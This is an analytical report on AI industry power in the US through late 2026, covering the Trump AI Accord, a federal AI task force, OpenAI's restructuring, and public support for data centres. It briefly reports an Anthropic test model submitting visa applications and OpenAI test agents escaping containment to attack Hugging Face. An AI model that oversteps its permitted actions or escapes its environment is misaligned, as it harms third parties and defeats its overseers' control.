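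The government gets very little from this agreement. Each company chooses its own auditor, and every report goes to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. It also contains no penalties, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

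The companies got little in return. The Accord does not exempt them from any existing state or federal law. Large companies could evidently decline to sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the same White House meeting and did not sign.

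Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from mostly the same companies in July and September 2023. Biden's administration was much more willing to regulate AI than Trump's, yet both obtained voluntary pledges, so the Accord is weak evidence of an unusual bond between Trump and the industry.

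The promise to meet and set standards is more unusual because it requires competitors to cooperate. Crowell & Moring warn that it may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued several AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. This is difficult for anyone worried about concentrated power, because common safety standards could stop a reckless company from endangering everyone, but regular meetings among the leading developers could also help them keep newcomers out.

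### Jay Clayton's task force

Five days after the Accord was signed, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The name follows an order from the same day as the Accord that told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The force's chairman and the new AI czar is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, finance and prosecution, including more than three years as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He had not worked as an AI researcher or a technology executive.

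His three deputies are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as members and Sacks as an outside participant. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Congress has no part in it. Democratic representative Lori Trahan criticised the group for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, and fellow Democratic representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would bring concrete protections.

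The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

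*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that they discussed no new laws or rules. But that week the force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and under its charter the group will consider whether such reporting should be required by law. If Congress required it, the government would gain its first firm power in this area, and the companies would lose some of their control over what officials know.

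On 3 December the task force met the six signatories to agree on dates. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they would put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

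The Accord has produced a timetable, which many voluntary pledges do not. It is less clear how much the companies will have to change. Crowell & Moring observe that many AI developers already had internal safety teams before they signed. An outside auditor would add more if it could examine the models and publish its findings, but the Accord doesn't promise either.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the founding memorandum of 13 October, under which prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks them to, before they open an investigation involving AI, bring charges or settle a case. Large departments often coordinate cases like this to keep their offices from interfering with each other. The arrangement would also let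 political appointees learn early about a case against a company that the president likes or dislikes.

### Control or only access?

The ties between AI companies and the US government gave both sides plenty of access, meaning that each could get a hearing, a contract or a post from the other. The best test of control, the ability to make the other side do something it would otherwise refuse, came in June 2025, when Musk and Trump fell out.

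Musk, the largest donor of 2024, had just left DOGE when he objected that Trump's tax and spending bill would add too much to the national debt. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk responded by threatening to retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries NASA's astronauts, but then backed down. Congress passed the bill despite Musk's opposition, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

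Trump did not control Musk either, since Musk announced a new political party the next day. But neither man carried out his threats. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. Ten days after the signing, xAI was among the companies with new Pentagon agreements, and by 2026 Musk was again spending hundreds of millions of dollars on Republican candidates. This fits Axios' claim that the two sides need each other. But although the government could not do without SpaceX's rockets, nobody has shown that it depended on xAI's models in the same way, and three other companies had agreements for similar work.

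In September 2026 some AI companies asked for more regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported, and three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to pace its development and let outside evaluators into its laboratories. Trump continued to argue that heavy oversight would weaken the US against China, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The companies ended up with a voluntary Accord, which is less than OpenAI and Anthropic would have got if they controlled AI policy.

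However, others in the industry had reason to be pleased, including Leading the Future's investors, who had spent tens of millions of dollars in favour of light regulation. Even a request for binding rules can be self-interested, because a national law might replace stricter state laws. OpenAI's position is hard to determine because its president, Greg Brockman, helped to pay for the campaign against strict rules. The New York Times reported that he withdrew a further $25 million donation to the network in September, the same month as OpenAI's appeal, but the timing alone does not show that the two were connected. The episode is good evidence that the industry does not govern as a single bloc, but much weaker evidence against some of its members having heavy influence.

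The government's leverage over the companies is harder to measure because much of it is informal. The task force can't impose penalties itself, but Ferguson's commission is among the regulators investigating alleged harms from AI, and Michael's department buys the companies' products. A company might agree to these officials' requests for fear of an investigation or lost government sales. A voluntary system leaves much more to the president's discretion than a statute, which would also bind the officials by defining what they may demand and letting companies challenge them in court. In its first two months the task force made requests and set deadlines, and there is no public sign that it offered leniency in exchange for loyalty.

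The companies' ties are mostly to one administration. Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, which counted them while some races were still uncalled. Novak, who is openly hostile to Trump, thinks the executives courted Trump for commercial reasons and will distance themselves as he weakens. He expects the new Congress to open investigations from January 2027 that could make their cooperation with Trump look like a bad business decision.

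## What did the fights over OpenAI's structure show?

OpenAI's founders gave it an unusual legal structure that let a nonprofit board overrule the company's executives and investors. In late 2024 OpenAI set out to end this arrangement, but over the following year two state attorneys general made the company keep part of it. The dispute is relevant to Forethought's worry that an AI company could have a chief executive whom nobody can stop.

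### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors. The subsidiary capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and everything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

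The nonprofit's board governed the company and could dismiss the chief executive, reject a deal or stop the release of a model. It had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Only a minority of board members could own a stake in the company, and those members could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and the licences held by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, did not cover AGI.

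OpenAI's structure addressed two concerns about extreme power concentration. The nonprofit's board could restrain an ambitious chief executive, and the cap on investors' profits would send most of an enormous AI fortune to a charity. But a board is a check only if its members use their powers and other people go along with them. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. After that, critics doubted that the nonprofit could overrule the company, whatever the law allowed.

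### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The PBC would run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would get shares in the PBC and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health and education. Investors were pressing for the change, and Reuters had reported in September that the terms of a new funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap.

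Charity law gave state officials a say in OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities that hold assets in his state, ran a separate investigation.

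Campaigners pressed both offices to act. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit was about to give up control of a company, and that buyers normally pay a premium for control. He estimated that premium at $30 billion or more, according to The Markup (2025). He also thought the Stargate data-centre venture showed that the nonprofit's board lacked "any meaningful authority" over the company. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

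OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025. The company would still become a PBC, with ordinary shares and no profit cap, but the nonprofit would keep control of it. But ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. The Delaware Department of Justice says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This is probably true, because OpenAI's own announcement also mentioned its talks with both offices, though officials have a reason to claim the credit.

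### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake that San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* valued at $130 billion, and rights to more shares later. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the power to appoint the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

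| | Design of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | Nonprofit board | The company's own board | Foundation, through Class N shares |
| Limit on investors' profits | Up to 100 times the investment for the first investors | None | None |
| Nonprofit's share of the wealth | Everything above the cap | A block of shares | About 26%, plus rights to more |
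| Who can halt a release on safety grounds | Nonprofit board | The company's own board | A committee of the foundation's board |

Microsoft also got new terms. According to Fortune (2025), it gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI "is verified", whichever comes first. An independent panel must verify that AGI has been reached, so OpenAI's board can no longer decide this alone. Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if the models reach AGI before then.

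### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in return for a set of commitments. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, contains the fuller list. The main ones are these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
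- The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.
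- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The safety rule is stricter than ordinary PBC law, which would let directors weigh safety against profit. The foundation can also use the company's research, models and staff for free, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what the foundation needs.

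But the memorandum has gaps. The foundation keeps control only "so long as" it holds the Class N shares, and its own board may give them up. The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Bonta can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the deal, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so to stop it he would have to persuade the board or go to court. The foundation needs only two directors who do not sit on the company's board, so all the others may sit on both. Those who do must take annual training on their duty to the mission, and the company's own compliance officer helps teach it.

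Bonta had economic as well as legal reasons to settle. The memorandum begins with OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise among his achievements, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sought much more than the attorneys general had. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied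 that no binding agreement had required it to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI needs vast funding, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat, Vowing to Appeal*.

Musk lost because he sued too late. Nine jurors in Oakland reached that finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation. The law allowed three years for the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for his claims, and jurors found that any harm to him had come earlier. Musk had told them that he only understood the full extent of OpenAI's change in 2023.

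Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict.

Musk promised to appeal. Because other claims in the case are still open, he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one the day after the verdict. When Mondaq described the case, some time after 10 August, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his promise. The appeal xAI filed that summer concerns a different lawsuit, over trade secrets.

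The rest of the Oakland case is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging investors from backing them and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing. Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments and appointed a mediator. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. In Texas, Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case over the use of ChatGPT on Apple's iPhones. Apple settled in September 2026, and OpenAI faces a jury trial on 15 March 2027.

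A victory for Musk would have been ambiguous evidence about power concentration. It would have shown that a court could discipline the leaders of a frontier lab, but it would also have crippled the main rival of Musk, who owns a lab himself. In 2018 Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI by acquiring a majority stake or merging it into his car company, Tesla. Altman, Brockman and a third co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, refused.

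### Did the limit give way, or did the state restore it?

People who compare the outcome with the 2019 design see a legal limit on a company's leaders that failed once it became expensive. The profit cap is gone, so the nonprofit would no longer receive nearly all of the money if OpenAI made an extreme fortune. The nonprofit's board proposed surrendering its control, though it existed to resist such a plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Weissman's view that the remaining control "is illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is arguably a counterexample, though its reversal supports Weissman's broader point.

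The outcome looks much better than the plan of December 2024. The two attorneys general held no shares in OpenAI and had no AI-specific law to use, yet they got a company with powerful investors to drop the central part of its plan. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the conversion, had little reason to flatter OpenAI. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

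Both accounts are partly right, since commercial pressure prevailed on the financial terms and the officials did on formal control. The courts had less influence than Musk's lawsuit might suggest, because no judge ordered OpenAI to change anything. The campaigns' influence is harder to judge. They had no legal power, and both reviews might have ended the same way without them, but their petition gave Bonta public support for challenging one of his state's most valuable companies.

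This success would be hard to repeat elsewhere. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. Google, Meta and xAI have no nonprofit parent, so no official could have demanded these terms from them.

### Has the foundation used its powers?

The foundation has used its power to appoint directors. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the foundation's board in September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published a year after the agreement, says that only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, do not also sit on the company's board. Having two such directors meets the minimum in the memorandum. Altman is one of the nine who sit on both boards, so he helps govern the foundation that supervises him.

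Musk's lawsuit revealed some of the directors' other interests. Altman has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to court filings cited by the *OpenAI Report Card*. The report card also says that he, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Such interests are common among technology executives and don't prove that any contract was bad, but they are a reason to want more than two directors who have no role in the company.

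The foundation has also begun to spend money. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, puts its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its grants that year at $41 million, about 0.02% of its assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation had only about $14 million when the year began and received its shares in October. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December 2026 it had approved a further $1 billion in eight months. Nearly all the foundation's wealth is still in OpenAI, so it would lose money if it halted an important model.

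There is no public sign that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has ever used its power to halt a release. The clearest occasion for it to intervene came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Halting releases would not have prevented the attack, since the agents ran on experimental models. But the committee also oversees safety practices during development and could have demanded better containment.

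On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued over the attack. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company. Lawyers often sue a parent together with its subsidiary, so this alone does not mean Bonta blames the committee. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson for OpenAI objects that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has found.

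The lawsuit suggests that Bonta's office did not learn everything it wanted to know through its seat at regular meetings. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. The lawsuit also shows that the state kept its power to act after approving the restructuring.

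Outsiders cannot conclude from the lack of vetoes that the foundation has no control. Executives may not propose what they expect the committee to refuse, and a delayed model could reflect either the committee's orders or the company's own caution. Better evidence of control would be a decision that cost the company money, that its managers had opposed, and that the committee had explained publicly. It would also help to know whether the committee has its own technical staff or relies on the people it is supposed to check. The foundation board's agreement with management would be better evidence of independent judgment if most board members had no role in the company.

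However, giving the foundation real control would not spread power very widely. Its directors choose their own successors, so 11 unelected people would make the most important decisions about OpenAI's models. The attorneys general are the main outside check on them.

A stock-market listing may reveal more about who controls OpenAI. The company filed confidentially for one in June 2026, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). Before selling shares to the public, OpenAI must publish a prospectus explaining who can appoint and remove its directors and which directors have dealings with the company. New shareholders would then know what rights the foundation has over their investment, and they might press the foundation to give up its Class N shares. The memorandum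 would require the foundation to give Bonta's office three weeks' notice of such a change, but not to notify the public.

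## How much of the large US computing build-out is backed by the state?

Private companies are paying for most of the new compute in the US, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The federal government has put in little of its own money but has provided land, faster permits, tax relief and, at one site, foreign money from a trade deal. A project is state-backed if a government supports it through money, ownership, guarantees, land, permits or export licences. Nearly every large US data centre would qualify, because some of the tax relief is open to any company, so asking what kind of support each one gets is more useful.

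### Stargate

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* describes a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years in computing for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for financing and OpenAI for operations.

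The partners did not already have all this money. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank was to borrow part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders. Lazzaro (2025), in *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech*, thought the announcement looked like a bundle of earlier deals and loose plans, put together to give Trump an early political win. DataCenter Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* noted at the time that the first site was probably one in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle was already developing and leasing from Crusoe.

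Stargate has since become a name for many sites with different owners. The partners added five more sites in September 2025, bringing planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and investment to over $400 billion within three years, according to SoftBank (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Much of the build-out was still under construction in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed that site, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, as unfinished in September. Epoch expects it to hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2028. Vantage Data Centers is building another campus for OpenAI, Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas. Construction was well under way in October, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026),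 relaying a Data Center Knowledge report, described serious risks to the Stargate project 18 months after its launch and said the organisers still had to prove they could turn the plan into working infrastructure.

OpenAI's largest planned site is a 10-gigawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate it, and OpenAI has leased it for 20 years, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032.

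The government's role in Stargate's launch was mostly to host the announcement. Chen notes that the venture involved no public funds, so it is a poor example of the merger between state and industry that Axios described in 2025, and the Ohio campus is a better one.

### Forms of government support

The Ohio campus occupies the Energy Department's former uranium enrichment plant and private land nearby. AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reports that the plant was one of 16 federal sites the department had offered to technology companies. Three members of Trump's cabinet came to announce the project. The department said $33.3 billion for the gas power plants would come from Japan, under the trade and investment agreement Trump had announced the year before. A private developer could not have negotiated such an agreement, though the money does not come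 from American taxpayers.

Elsewhere, support takes several other forms.

| Form of support | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | March 2026: the Energy Department announced the Ohio campus | Room for 10 gigawatts of data centres |
| Money from a trade deal | March 2026: Japanese funding for the campus's gas plants | $33.3 billion |
| Permits | July 2025: Trump ordered faster environmental approval of data centres | No payment |
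| Energy | Late 2026: a federally owned utility connected SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis | Almost 1 gigawatt, according to Musk |
| Equity stakes | August 2025: the government bought 9.9% of Intel | $8.9 billion |
| National laboratories | July 2025: the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory and three other sites for private data centres | No price by January 2026 |
| Tax treatment | 2025: computer equipment was exempt from Trump's tariffs | About $19 billion in lost revenue |
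| Loans and guarantees | October 2025: OpenAI suggested federal loan programmes for power lines | No award announced by January 2026 |

Federal law normally requires developers to assess a project's environmental effects before they build if a federal agency is heavily involved. Trump's permit orders on data centres, coal and nuclear power tell agencies to make more use of categorical exclusions, which let whole classes of projects skip that analysis. Chen points out that this gives nearby residents fewer chances to object. The time saved may be worth more to the companies than a modest grant, but its value is hard to estimate.

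The energy orders aimed to increase the supply of coal and nuclear power, but new reactors take years to build. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the utility in Memphis, could offer power much sooner. Skidmore (2026) notes in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that the utility did not confirm Musk's figure or say how much power was available at once.

The equity stakes are the clearest case of public ownership, though none is in a company that trains leading AI models. The five deals on Chen's list, for chips, lithium and rare earths, total about $10.2 billion, most of it for Intel. The Intel money came from a 2022 law that Congress designed to provide grants and loans for chip factories. In the much smaller deal with the mining company MP Materials, the Pentagon also promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at double the market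 price.

Much of the tax relief is not specific to AI. Trump's 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment at once instead of over several years, whether they buy chips or farm machinery. Local tax breaks are more selective. In draft terms published for comment in November, Pike County (2026) proposed to exempt each of up to 17 data-centre buildings in Ohio from property tax for 15 years, in return for payments that would total $1.5 billion if the developer builds all 17.

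The government has been slower to take on the companies' financial risks. Trump's July 2025 order told the Commerce Department to support qualifying data-centre projects with loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. In October OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and pointed to two federal loan programmes that could help pay for power lines. Three months later, Chen found that officials had still not announced what help they would give.

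OpenAI got its guarantee in Ohio from Nvidia. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it would pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. Lilly (2026) adds in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia's share price had fallen 5% after reports of a $250 billion guarantee. Nvidia wants the campus to go ahead because it will sell the chips for it. The arrangement suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay rent was not enough security on its own, and that Nvidia was more willing than the government to make up the difference.

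### How public and private money compare

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The government's five equity deals total about 1.4% of the 2026 figure. The tariff exemption, the largest federal subsidy in the table, was worth less than 5% of what the four companies spent in 2025, and other importers shared it. The comparison is rough because the $725 billion includes projects abroad and non-AI projects such as Amazon's warehouses, but no reasonable adjustment would make the government the main investor.

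Chen agrees that data centres have no shortage of private capital. He thinks federal policy is meant to make returns more certain, so that the investment continues. Investors have reason to worry about those returns. J.P. Morgan estimated that $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure worldwide would need $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to give investors a 10% return. Many of the loans are secured by chips, which lose value quickly.

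Public support could therefore become much larger in a crash. A rescue would be a good test of the AI Now Institute's claim that the government can hardly let these companies fail. If the government covered the losses and left the same executives and shareholders in charge, that would be far stronger evidence of a privileged few than anything in the table.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

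Ownership of compute matters for the concentration of power because whoever controls the chips can decide how large an AI workforce is and whom it works for. Even ordinary commercial disputes show some of this leverage. Lazzaro reports that OpenAI blamed product delays on a shortage of compute from Microsoft, then its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft loosened that arrangement when Stargate was announced, letting OpenAI buy from rival providers if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity itself.

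No single company owns most of the largest sites. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, a market commentary that is very favourable to Musk's company, collects figures from company filings and Epoch AI's database:

- SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had installed chips that could draw 1.4 gigawatts by June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier.
- Meta had about 1.6 gigawatts running at its Hyperion site in Louisiana by October.
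- Amazon had about 0.9 gigawatts running at Project Rainier in Indiana.
- Microsoft plans about 2.3 gigawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by May 2028.

These figures can't be used to calculate shares of all AI compute, because they mix installed, running and planned capacity and leave out the companies' other sites and all of Google's. They are evidence against one company already having a commanding lead, since at least three had sites of around a gigawatt or more.

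The companies that own data centres are often not the ones using them, either. Heffernan reports that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 more of SpaceX's chips. Musk therefore earns money by supplying two of his main AI rivals, and he would lose much of it if he kept the chips for himself.

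Tenants can lose their rented computing power at short notice. After an initial period, either side can reportedly end the Google agreement with 90 days' notice. Google could probably cope because it has plenty of chips of its own, but a smaller tenant on the same terms might have to stop training a model or cut off customers. A landlord who cared more about power than rent could seriously damage such a tenant by ending the agreement.

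Several organisations will have some control over the same chips in Ohio. The federal government owns part of the land, SB Energy will own the buildings and OpenAI will use them. Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of the computing equipment, and is also guaranteeing part of the lease and buying $1.5 billion of shares in SB Energy. None of them could easily run the campus alone. But Nvidia is involved in almost every stage, so a count of data-centre owners may leave out the company with the most influence.

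### The Texas pause

Data centres also need electricity, water and permission to build, and state and local officials can withhold some of these. The biggest test of that power in 2026 came in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican ally of Trump, ordered an audit on 3 August of every data centre trying to join the main state grid and said none could go ahead until it was finished. A year earlier, he had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put requests for power at more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and attributed about 90% of the requested power to data centres.

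The order did less than it seemed to. As KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) explains, it mainly affected about 300 projects of at least 75 megawatts. It did not stop data centres that were smaller, outside the main grid or supplied by their own power plants. Developers of the large projects had to prove that they were ready to build, which the grid operator, ERCOT, had already planned to require. ERCOT also kept its target date of April 2027 for finishing its study of how much power each project could have. Within weeks Abbott was announcing that large technology companies complied with his rules, although it was unclear how the state would hold them to their promises.

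On 21 September Abbott went further and told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) notes that the order affected developers who had planned to avoid the grid by generating their own power. Campaigners found in October that some permits were still getting through, and the regulator responded by shutting down its automated filing system.

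The threat of refusal did make companies more cooperative. Before the audit, Texas officials asked 377 data-centre firms about their power and water use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT got answers for 93% of 465 projects once access to the grid depended on the audit. The two surveys covered different groups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

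Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter pause. The regulator resumed issuing permits less than two weeks later, and on 19 November it approved a gas plant of nearly 2.6 gigawatts for Stargate Frontier. Cleanview estimates that Texas could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts of such plants before Hinojosa takes over on 19 January 2027. She has said she cannot stop data centres that already have permits. The pause on grid connections was apparently still in force on 28 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

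Opposition has been strong elsewhere too. New York has a statewide moratorium on data centres, and some Ohio residents petitioned for a constitutional ban on the largest ones. In Memphis, campaigners fought SpaceX over gas turbines they said had no permits. The company reportedly agreed to remove 69 of them over a year, but it won approval for a permanent power plant. The federal utility then connected Colossus 2 to the grid.

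Local consent limits how fast companies can build, and a firm that needs a governor's permission for a power plant does not seem to have escaped political control. But the limit is weakest for sites that already have their permits, and Texas has now approved about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres that may not need the grid. The Texas audit covered electricity, water, noise, tax breaks and ownership, but gave the state no say over which AI models run in a data centre or whose orders they follow.

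## Did the Gulf deals of 2025 give autocracies control of frontier computing?

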